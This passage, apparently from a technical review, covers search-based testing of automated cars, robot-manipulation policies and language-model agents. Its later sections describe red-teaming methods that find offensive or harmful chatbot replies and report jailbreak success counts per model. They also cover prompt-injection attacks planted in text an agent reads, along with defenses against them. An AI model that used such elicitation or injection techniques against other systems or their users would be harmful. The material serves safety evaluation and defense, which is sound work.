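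Both approaches can pass a car that drove badly before the emergency. A check that starts at the cut-in doesn't test whether the car should already have slowed down. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) avoids this problem for automated valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h by requiring these systems to avoid every collision in their direction of travel, with no exception for late cut-ins. Under the braking assumptions above, a car at 30 km/h needs about 8 meters to stop. If someone could step out 4 meters ahead, the car would have to slow to about 20 km/h or less before anyone appeared.

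The GoMentum collision was avoidable by any of these standards. The car had braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated. The European rules require a car going up to 60 km/h to avoid any pedestrian in plain view crossing at 5 km/h or less, and the pedestrian in this test walked at 3.6 km/h.

### What regulators accept as evidence

The European rules suggest 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as one possible safety target. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with random driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years of nonstop driving by one vehicle. No manufacturer could do this before approval, so the rules also rely on chosen scenarios.

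The rules list a minimum set of scenarios and require the manufacturer to add others that cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations". The manufacturer must document how it generated them. Engineers start with a general situation, such as a cut-in, and then choose the speeds and distances. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) calls the most specific level a *concrete* scenario, and a falsification search could contribute at this level. Under the rules, parameters also shouldn't be limited to values already seen in recorded data, which favors searching over replaying old accidents.

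A manufacturer can't get approval through simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness physical tests, and it chooses the combinations of parameters itself. This matters because a manufacturer running its own search has an interest in finding few failures.

A UN forum adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human. They must support this with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An amendment proposed that month, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers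 document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Comparing simulated and track results, as was done at GoMentum, could supply that information.

The new regulations put less weight on fixed pass/fail tests than on the *safety case*, a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs reports from the drafting sessions both this emphasis and a greater reliance on monitoring after release. A search that found no failures could be part of a safety case, but an assessor would need to know its budget, its search space and how well it detects known faults. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating the rules into its own system or give notice of why it can't.

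### From a crash to a repair

The driving studies give much stronger evidence that searching finds failures than that it makes cars safer. The SimFusion and Hong Kong studies reported only simulated failures. Fremont and colleagues reproduced failures on a real car and traced them to particular parts of the software, but they did not repair Apollo, and their hardware limited them to a version from January 2019. Feng and colleagues measured crash rates and left training on near misses to later work.

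Engineers had earlier carried out the full cycle in aviation. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) lists a project that used VerifAI to falsify, debug and retrain a system that taxis an aircraft.

Checking a repair can take far fewer runs than estimating a crash rate. The F cases at GoMentum failed in five of eight track runs. If a repaired car completed eight runs of the same cases without a violation, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because at the old failure rate the chance of that is about 1 in 2,600. Those runs would provide little evidence about other scenarios, since a planner that no longer inches toward hesitating pedestrians might stop where it shouldn't. In the whole simulated scenario, 2% of random cases failed, so it would take about 150 runs without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the rate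 had dropped. Searching the repaired software again could reveal new faults at the same time.

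## Robot arms tested on few real trials

Testers can run only a limited number of trials on a real robot arm, as with cars on a test track. They are usually testing a *policy*, a neural network that has learned from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials. A policy that succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials could still fail 14% of the time.

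### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, describe RoboART, a method from Google DeepMind and Princeton that predicts how a change in the surroundings will affect a policy without running the robot in the changed conditions. It has three steps:

1. **Edit.** An image-editing model takes photographs from the start of ordinary runs and changes one condition, for example by adding a person or turning the light blue. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a second model picks the best or rejects them all.
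2. **Measure.** The program feeds each edited image to the policy and reads out the *embedding*, the list of numbers with which the network represents what the camera sees. The image's anomaly score is its average distance from the most similar training images, measured between embeddings.
3. **Predict.** The program flags every image whose score exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of images flagged.

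The threshold comes from the policy's known success rate. The two policies in the study succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so the threshold is set to flag about 35% of unedited images. If it then flags 90 of 100 images edited to change the table height, the predicted success rate is 10%. No theory guarantees that a policy fails on images that look unusual to it, so the method needed testing on hardware.

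Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials of a grasping task, with at least 20 per policy in each of twelve conditions: three colors of light, three table colors, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a changed table height. RoboART predicted two results that were hard to guess. Changing the table height by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference.

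The average gap between predicted and measured success was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The paper describes 0.19 as roughly the noise level of 20 trials, but this overstates the noise. A perfect prediction would differ from a 20-trial measurement by at most 0.09 on average, so noise could explain most of the 0.10 gap but only about half of the 0.19 gap.

With an average error of 0.19, predictions often put conditions in the middle of a ranking in the wrong order. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the predictions will misorder two conditions with true success rates of 60% and 40% in 28% of cases, compared with 13% if the average error is 0.10. Even with the larger error, they will misorder conditions with rates of 65% and 10% only about 5% of the time. The measured rank correlations, 0.8 and 0.7, mean that a condition was typically two or three places out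 of position among the twelve. The predictions are accurate enough to choose a few conditions for real trials, but not to replace the trials.

The ranking also depends on the program's settings. For the second policy, the rank correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.75, depending on how many training images the program used and how many neighbors it averaged over. A tester without hardware results would not know which settings to choose.

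The researchers then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst, and trained it further on them. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lights and table colors, for which they had collected no new demonstrations. But they compared the policy only with itself before the extra training, not with one trained further on three randomly chosen conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using the predictions to choose conditions and how much from three more hours of data.

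RoboART can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object. It also isn't yet a search, because the tester lists the conditions in advance. Majumdar and colleagues suggest exploring further around the conditions with the worst predictions. A prediction requires no trial, so such a search could cover thousands of conditions, but it would tend to pick out badly edited images, which differ from the policy's usual inputs because of editing errors rather than the condition being tested.

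### Bending objects until the robot fails

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search over object shapes. Their program moves a few *handle points* on a digital model of an object, holds other points fixed and computes a smooth surface in between. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, uses four views of the object to suggest handle points whose movement would be plausible and likely to make the robot fail.

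The search keeps a population of deformed shapes. In each round, it shifts a random subset of each shape's handle points and tests the new shape in many simulated runs from random starting positions. It then copies the shapes with the lowest success rates into the next round. Each run only passes or fails, but averaging many runs gives a graded score that the search can use to compare shapes. This works only if a run takes little enough compute to repeat dozens of times per shape.

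On 22 household objects, the full method cut a grasping policy's success rate by 76.3% relative to the original shapes. Random changes to randomly chosen handle points cut it by 63.3%, so most of the reduction was possible without guidance. With a limit on how far the handle points could move on average, the full method still reduced the success rate by 58.3%.

They then 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them on real arms, with 40 trials for each deformed plug and 20 for each deformed household object.

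| Object | Original shape, real | Deformed, simulated | Deformed, real | Deformed, real, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug to insert, shape 1 | 90% | 25% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Plug to insert, shape 2 | 90% | 45% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle to grasp | 80% | not listed | 30% | not tested |
| Screwdriver to grasp | 90% | not listed | 35% | not tested |

The drops are far too large to be due to chance, and the simulator predicted the plug results to within ten points. Unlike the driving studies, the plug experiments also completed the full cycle from finding a failure to fixing it. The search found a failure, the real robot reproduced it, and retraining in simulation fixed it on the real robot with little harm to performance on the original plug. However, the retrained policies were tested on the same shapes they had trained on, so a new search might still find other shapes that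 make them fail.

### Choosing the next real trial

When no simulator is good enough, testers can use a surrogate model to choose which real trials to run. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this on π0, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a robot policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction as input. They varied the object's position on the table, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, and ran all 2,331 feasible combinations across three tasks, which took about 39 hours at roughly a minute each. They could then use the recorded results to simulate testing the combinations in any order.

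They scored each trial by how far the arm got, not just by whether it succeeded. In the task of setting a cup upright, a trial scored 1 if the gripper reached the cup, 2 if it grabbed the cup, 3 if the cup ended up standing, and 0 otherwise. Like a robustness value, this score distinguishes near misses from attempts that were far from succeeding.

The best version of their method trains four small neural networks on the results so far and picks the trial on which they disagree most:

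score(*x*) = uncertainty of the averaged prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions.

Suppose two networks predict a 100% chance that the robot will succeed at *x* and two predict 0%. The average prediction is 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty, and the individual predictions have none, so the score is 1. If all four predict 50%, the score is 0, because the networks already agree and another trial would provide little information.

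Starting after 30 random trials, this kind of selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to match the best accuracy random testing reached in 100. Still, all the methods stopped improving with some error remaining, and Liao and colleagues call random testing a strong baseline. At a minute per trial, the saving is 20 to 40 minutes per task, though it would matter more if each trial took an hour.

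The method was designed to map performance everywhere, so it runs tests where the predicted score is uncertain, even if that score is high. A search for failures would need an acquisition function that also favors low predicted scores.

Liao and colleagues also tested whether predicted failures are good places to collect new training data, an assumption behind RoboART's experiment. They retrained the cup policy on demonstrations either from the points the surrogate predicted would be worst or from failures observed in trials. The average score over all the conditions tested rose by 0.45 with the predicted failures and by 0.61 with the observed ones, although the observed failures were milder. Observed failures also led to more improvement on a second task. Some of the predicted worst points may be so hard that training on them doesn't carry over to other conditions.

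*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the cost of rearranging the scene between tasks. Its selection rule divides a trial's expected information by (λ × switching cost + 1), where λ sets how much the cost matters. With λ = 1 and a switching cost of 3, a trial on a new task needs four times the expected information of a trial on the current task to score equally. On recorded results, the method estimated each policy's average score on each task more accurately for the same cost. It was only marginally better than random choice at predicting the full spread of outcomes, which includes the rare bad ones. The results can't be summarized as a single number of trials saved.

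### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues combine a small number of real trials with a large number of simulated runs. Their method, SureSim, draws *n* + *N* situations at random, simulates them all and repeats a random *n* of them on the robot. It then computes

estimated real score = average simulated score over all *n* + *N* situations + average of (real − simulated) over the *n* repeated ones.

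If the simulated average is 0.70 and real scores average 0.08 lower in the situations repeated on the real robot, the estimate is 0.62. SureSim needs only this average gap, whereas the multi-fidelity equation for driving simulators predicts a different gap for each input. SureSim can therefore put a confidence interval around the estimate without assuming anything about how the simulator errs.

The correction helps only if the simulator tracks the real robot closely enough. Let σᵣ and σₛ be the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ their correlation across situations. The variance of the gap is

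σᵣ² + σₛ² − 2ρσᵣσₛ,

which is smaller than σᵣ² only if ρ > σₛ / (2σᵣ). When the two scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

The experiments support this. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on about 120 other objects, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. With 60 objects tested on the robot and 700 more in simulation, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Matching the narrower interval with only real trials would have taken over 25% more hardware effort, according to the paper. Each object took five robot runs, so simulation avoided roughly 75 to 100 runs.

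For π0, tested with objects at four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out the fourth position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The fourth position was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality, and that difference apparently accounted for nearly all of the simulator's ability to predict the policy's failures.

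An interval at the 90% level is guaranteed to miss the true average at most 10% of the time, however bad the simulator is. But the guarantee requires all the situations to come from the same distribution, and in these experiments the additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. Like the rule of three, it also requires random draws rather than the results of a directed search. And you can't tell from an interval 0.16 wide around an average score whether a policy does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs.

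### Video models as simulators

Building a physics simulator takes a lot of work because someone has to model the objects, cameras and friction. A *video world model* learns from recordings instead. It takes the current camera image and the robot's next movement and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images, and the loop continues until a person or another model evaluates the result.

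Developers usually validate these simulators by comparing success rates across several policies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real-world evaluation. This figure can't be converted into a number of real trials saved. It is also weak evidence about individual failures, since a simulator could rank policies perfectly without predicting which situations make any of them fail. Even the success rates could be wrong, because a simulator that overestimated each one by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1. SureSim depends instead on the correlation between real and simulated scores for one policy across many situations.

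Some of these simulators overestimate how well robots perform. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared policies from 20 starting positions per task and found slightly higher scores in the video model than in reality. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the video models it tested made tasks look easier than they were. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behavior, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying fault as a generated video that shows success where the real robot would have failed. A search for failures that relies on the simulator misses a counterexample each time this happens.

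Video models can also underrate policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies from 300 starting states each. The success rates from its video model differed from the reference rates by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. Those from an older video model differed by 8.3 points on average, and were 12 to 18 points too low for the three best policies. The reference rates also came from a simulator, so these figures leave out the gap between that simulator and a real robot.

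*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator's agreement with real trials depends on the policies tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that enters new states or exploits a flaw in the video. A search for failures creates this problem by design, because it steers toward unfamiliar states and favors any flaw that looks like a failure.

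### When the input is a picture and a sentence

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures of four vision-language-action models in a physics simulator. The task was to pick up one of seven objects, and the search varied the object, its position and its orientation. After each run, the program trained a classifier on all the results so far. One version of the search sorted new candidate scenes by how much they differed from earlier ones and ran the first one that the classifier predicted would fail. The table shows the share of 200 runs that failed, averaged over ten searches.

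| Model | Random scenes | Varied scenes, no classifier | Best version with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Kanwal and colleagues describe the first row as a drop in GR00T's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the model stayed the same and only the tests became harder. The search needed 1.5 runs per failure, compared with 2.8 for random testing. Its failures were also slightly more varied, covering 83% of the possible positions on the table rather than 78%.

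These results don't carry over to rare failures. Until the search has seen both a success and a failure, the classifier can't start and the program relies on variety alone, which here barely improved on random choice. If a model failed once in 1,000 runs, that first phase would probably take several times the budget of 200 runs.

The search also kept the instruction fixed. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) does the same, varying lighting, backgrounds and the positions of objects and cameras. Physical parameters like these suit the methods in the earlier sections. For example, a table height of 2 inches lies between 1 and 3, nearby heights usually give similar results, and almost any height within the limits is a fair test.

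No instruction lies halfway between "pick up the cup" and "push the cup", yet a surrogate model needs some measure of how similar the two are. Anwar and colleagues found that standard language embeddings gave too much weight to nouns, so different actions on the same object looked alike. Giving the verb 80% of the weight helped on some data sets, but the embeddings still predicted performance less well than ones fitted to the complete results. Many instructions are also invalid tests. If an instruction mentions a green block and there is none on the table, the robot's failure is uninformative, so the search has to change the instruction and the scene together.

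Images have too many dimensions to search directly. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimization handles about ten, and nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static. Testers therefore vary a few named conditions and generate the images with a simulator or an image editor, which limits the search to conditions that someone thought to name. Images of the same scene from different cameras must also be consistent. RoboART edits the overhead and wrist cameras' images separately, so an added object can have a different shape in each.

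One way to search over instructions is to have a model write them. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) gives a vision-language model the task and the robot's camera images, asks for several sets of instructions that the robot should be able to follow, and keeps the most varied set. Leading robot models failed on many such instructions. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) found that performance also fell substantially when the instructions were in other languages, and that a few critical moments in each run caused a disproportionate share of the failures.

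Passing such a test can also be misleading. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) cites an experiment on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, in which success did not fall when the instructions were reworded or even replaced with nonsense. The policy was replaying a memorized movement. A search over wordings would find little difference in success between them, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the policy understands language well. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) adds that LIBERO's instructions are short and follow templates, and that its fixed layouts may let a policy infer the task from the picture.

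A checker that uses only the objects' final positions would count the nonsense runs as successes. To expose the fault, the tester has to keep the scene the same but change the instructed goal, for example by naming a different object on the table, and update the specification to match.

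## Chatbots and tool-using agents

As with robot instructions, searching for a language model's failures requires a measure of how similar two sentences are. A model's wording is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply on one run and an unsafe reply on the next. A tester can search over prompts, over the model's possible responses to one prompt, or over the people and situations the model encounters.

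Two of the main studies, one from 2023 that picks prompts and one from 2025 that explores possible replies, compare their search with random choice with equal resources. The other main studies use weaker baselines or none.

### Picking prompts with a Gaussian process

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, applied Bayesian optimization to chatbots. *Red teaming* means attacking a system in order to find its faults. (This is a different team from the one that tested ACAS X.)

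The tester starts with a pool of tens of thousands to a million prompts, taken from dialogue datasets or written by a language model. A pretrained network turns each prompt into an embedding. Similar sentences get similar embeddings, so a Gaussian process can use the prompts already tried to predict how offensive the reply to a new prompt will be. After each query, a classifier scores the actual reply from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counts as a failure.

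To avoid finding variations of one failure, the program maximizes

offensiveness of the reply − λ × overlap in wording with the failures already found.

The program can calculate the overlap without querying the chatbot, so the Gaussian process only has to predict the first term. The program adjusts λ as it goes to keep the failures varied. A second version of the method also edits the chosen prompt by replacing a few words, and it uses another Gaussian process to predict which replacements will help.

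The table shows the share of 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot, that produced an offensive reply. The third method tries the most offensive prompts first and does not learn from the replies.

| Prompt pool | Random choice | Gaussian process | Most offensive prompts first | Gaussian process with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 39.1% |
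| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 41.3% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 65.2% |

For the same number of queries, the Gaussian process found 2 to 13 times as many failures as random choice. But sorting the prompts by offensiveness did even better on three of the five pools, because a chatbot tends to answer rude prompts rudely. Sorting requires running the classifier on the whole pool, but this takes little compute compared with querying a large model. As with the hand-written scores for the gearbox, a good guess about the cause of failure worked as well as a learned model.

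Editing brought the largest gains, and they didn't depend on offensive prompts. When Lee and colleagues removed every offensive prompt from two of the pools, a version of the editing method that also used the prompts' offensiveness scores still succeeded on 16% and 21% of queries, compared with less than 1% for random choice.

The budgets were 20,000 queries for BlenderBot, 10,000 for GPT-3 and 5,000 for two chatbots built on GPT-3.5. At the agent prices in the first section, 20,000 runs would cost roughly $15,000 to $250,000. Failures were common enough that random choice would have found the first one within about 170 queries on average, even in the hardest pool.

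Newer methods keep the loop but drop the fixed pool. A language model reads the earlier results and writes the next test itself.

### Broad and local search

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write questions that have a definite right answer. GPT-5.2 checks each answer with web search and Python before putting the question to the model under test. A Monte Carlo tree search selects which earlier question to build on.

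The program keeps two trees. In the broad one, it groups earlier questions by embedding, shows GPT-5.2 an example from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. In the local one, it asks for a small change to an earlier question, such as a different name or quantity. Within each tree, it chooses which question to follow up using the same kind of rule as the aircraft search. The rule favors questions whose follow-ups the model being tested often got wrong and adds a bonus for those with few follow-ups.

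The program then groups the failures by both topic and kind of error. To describe a group, it compares failures at the group's edge with similar questions the model answered correctly, so the description also covers where the weakness stops. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this produced 19 groups, while its failures on existing benchmarks formed only four.

Llama-3.1-8B got 71% to 90% of the questions wrong, depending on which benchmark supplied the starting questions. With two earlier automated methods, its error rates were 38% to 67% and 35% to 46%. Each question cost less than $0.10 on average. However, the main comparisons don't include GPT-5.2 writing questions without a tree, so GPT-5.2's skill at writing hard questions may account for much of the difference. The error rate also didn't vary consistently with the balance between broad and local search.

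These failures are wrong answers, not safety violations. The method relies on questions whose answers a program can verify, and few safety rules for agents can be checked against a known answer.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A tester who has seen no failures can still learn from how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this by a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. Like a robustness value, this probability distinguishes between prompts that a pass/fail record would simply mark as passes.

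Their forecast extrapolates from the worst prompts in a small test. If *p* is a prompt's elicitation probability, its score is ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that far enough into the tail,

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

The program fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extends the line.

Suppose that, among 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000 then cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, every further tenfold increase in prompts cuts it by another third. The worst of 10,000 prompts would have a probability of 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

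Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. About a third were too low, which is dangerous because it gives false reassurance.

A probability of 10⁻⁶ is too small to measure by sampling a few replies. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. When they sampled replies and checked their content, they needed 100 to 500 per prompt. Testing an agent 100 times in each of 1,000 situations would take 100,000 runs. If none failed, the rule of three would already put an upper bound of 0.003% on the average failure rate.

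The forecasts can also help divide a budget for writing test prompts between a cheap model and an expensive one. Following them led to the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Forecasting assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. A directed search doesn't need that assumption, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can find behavior "too rare to ever come up in practice" and can miss common failures by varying the wrong thing.

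Two papers from September 2026 take a middle course by choosing which tests to repeat more. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) samples every prompt a few times, then predicts which of the prompts that haven't failed are most likely to fail with more sampling. This raised the yield of hidden failures on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) concentrates an agent-testing budget on failures with serious consequences. It also notes that someone estimating average accuracy may instead want to test many tasks with few runs each.

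### Searching the tree of possible outputs

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. All its possible replies to a prompt therefore form a tree. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents BOA, a program that searches this tree for a harmful reply that the model is reasonably likely to give. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) also includes the results of the agent's tool calls in the tree, and argues that agent safety should be measured "by *search*, not sampling".

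BOA ignores runs that are too unlikely. Every long run has a tiny probability, so the cutoff has to depend on length. Let *L*(*n*) be the average probability of the first *n* tokens, taken over the runs that the agent would actually produce. A run of *n* tokens is *within budget* if its probability is at least

τ(*n*) = ε · *L*(*n*),

where the tester chooses ε. The result is a safety score between 0 and 1:

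safety score = total probability of safe runs within budget / total probability of all runs within budget.

Suppose three runs are within budget: two safe ones with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and an unsafe one with a probability of 0.1. The score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. The other 20% of the agent's behavior, spread over many less likely runs, does not affect the score.

That excluded part can be very large, because a few highly predictable outputs dominate the average in *L*(*n*). Suppose the model chooses between two options at every token, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. *L*(100) is then 0.82¹⁰⁰. A typical 100-token output takes the less likely option ten times, which makes it about 300,000 times less probable than *L*(100). With ε = 10⁻⁴, the usual value in the 2025 study, only about a third of the model's outputs would be within budget. At 500 tokens, fewer than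 one in 1,000 would be. Real models are nearly certain about many tokens, which reduces the effect, but an agent's runs are also much longer than 500 tokens. The score for a long run may therefore describe only the agent's most predictable behavior.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Grow.** Within one turn of the agent, BOA extends the output four tokens at a time, with up to ten alternatives at each point. It drops any continuation that is too unlikely.
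2. **Score.** A judge model rates how safe each branch looks. At each point the program samples five continuations of up to 100 tokens for the judge to assess.
3. **Choose.** Near the start of the turn, the program spreads its effort over different branches. Further in, it prefers those that look least safe.
4. **Act.** It samples several complete turns, carries out the tool calls in those that are likely enough, and starts a new tree from each result.
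5. **Combine.** The score at each point is the average of its branches' scores, weighted by probability. The score at the root is the answer.

A tool call with invalid syntax counts as safe, since it can't do anything.

### What BOA found and what it cost

Lin and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of safety tests for agents, with a limit of 600 seconds per prompt. (The paper also describes six prompts for each of eight risk categories, which makes 48, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.) They first ran every prompt with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes its most likely token, and then chose a mixture of prompts that all, some or none of the models had handled safely. The average scores depend on this mixture, so they are weak evidence of how often the agents misbehave in general use.

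Qwen2.5-32B averaged a score of 0.53 and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.52. On the prompts that every model had passed under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.88, so the search found unsafe behavior that a single greedy run had missed.

The researchers also compared two defenses on seven *prompt injection* attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. One defense tells the agent not to trust such text, and the other adds general safety reminders. The last two columns below are averages over all 72 prompts.

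| Model | Score, no defense | Specific defense | General defense | Tokens per prompt | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 92,900 | 358 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 6,700 | 122 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12,800 | 139 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1,100 | 190 |

The specific defense helped every model, but seven attacks are too few to measure by how much. Wording the attacks less conspicuously lowered all four undefended scores in a further test on the same seven cases.

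The whole experiment on the 72 prompts took about 16 hours of computing. Llama-3.1-8B used the most tokens because it kept making invalid tool calls and trying again. The 1,100 tokens for Llama-3.1-70B are suspiciously few. Five samples of 100 tokens at a single point use 500 tokens, so unless the count leaves those samples out, the program examined only about two points per prompt, which is hardly a search.

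### Search or sampling

Lin and colleagues compare BOA with one greedy run per prompt. Any method that makes several varied runs should find failures that a greedy run misses, so the comparison doesn't show whether search works better than random sampling. They estimate that BOA used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs for most of the models. If an agent misbehaves on 10% of runs, 10 random runs have a 65% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once, and 20 have an 88% chance.

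Random runs may even be better for measuring how safe an agent is. Fifteen random runs on each of 72 prompts would estimate the average share of safe runs with a standard error of at most 0.015, and they would include the unlikely runs that BOA leaves out. Random runs are also not biased toward branches that look unsafe. BOA's definition of its score corrects for that bias by weighting each run by its probability, but the paper's experimental section describes the score as the plain fraction of explored runs that were safe. If the program calculated it that way, the score depends on which branches the search explored.

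BOA isn't free of sampling either. It scores unfinished branches from sampled continuations, and it samples the turns that it carries forward.

The best evidence for search comes from the 2025 study of single replies. Lin and colleagues used 128 prompts to try to get harmful replies from eight models, and gave random sampling the same number of tokens as BOA.

| Model | Prompts broken by random sampling | Prompts broken by BOA |
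|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 117 | 122 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 41 | 44 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 18 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 18 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 6 | 10 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5 | 9 |

BOA did better on every model, with 281 total successes to 234. The gain was largest on Llama 3.1 (8B), where BOA doubled the number of successes, and negligible on models that readily gave harmful replies. Search therefore helps find harmful replies that are possible but uncommon, which is a different task from measuring how common they are.

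If BOA finishes searching the tree, it can also establish that no harmful reply exists within the budget, which sampling can never do. But the tree is usually too big to finish. On Llama 3.1 (8B), 70% of the searches ran out of time, and only eight of the 128 prompts ended with a completed search and no harmful reply. BOA did better on Llama 3.1 (70B), completing the search on about 45% of prompts. Even these results depend on the judge being right about which replies are harmful.

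BOA needs two kinds of access that many testers don't have. The first is access to the probability of each token and the ability to make the model continue from any point. A developer has this for its own model, but an outsider testing a commercial agent often sees only the finished text and the tool calls. The second is an environment that BOA can return to an earlier state. If one of an agent's two likely next actions is to delete a file, BOA has to restore the file after trying that action and before trying the other. It can do that in a sandbox, but it can't unsend an email or undo a payment. BOA also assumes that a tool always returns the same result for the same call, which isn't true of a live website.

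Long runs are also hard to search. An agent's run of 100,000 tokens contains 25,000 four-token pieces, whereas the 2025 searches of Llama 3.1 reached a depth of only about 20 tokens in ten minutes. Larger pieces would let the search go deeper but make its choices coarser. Even a thorough BOA search of one prompt can't show what the agent would do for a different user.

### Evolving difficult users

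Tests of customer-service agents usually have a language model play the customer, and this simulated customer tends to be more cooperative than real people. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents TIPER, a method that searches for customer behavior that makes an agent fail. TIPER evolves a *persona*, a written instruction on how the customer should behave, such as giving only one detail at a time.

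In each of 15 rounds, GPT-5.5 reads conversations between the agent and the current persona and rewrites the persona to exploit a weakness. The program tries the new version on about ten tasks, twice each. If the agent does worse than before, the program tests the persona on a larger set of 20 to 30 tasks. It keeps up to three personas, favoring ones that cause failures on different tasks, and finally picks the one that led to the lowest agent score for testing on new tasks.

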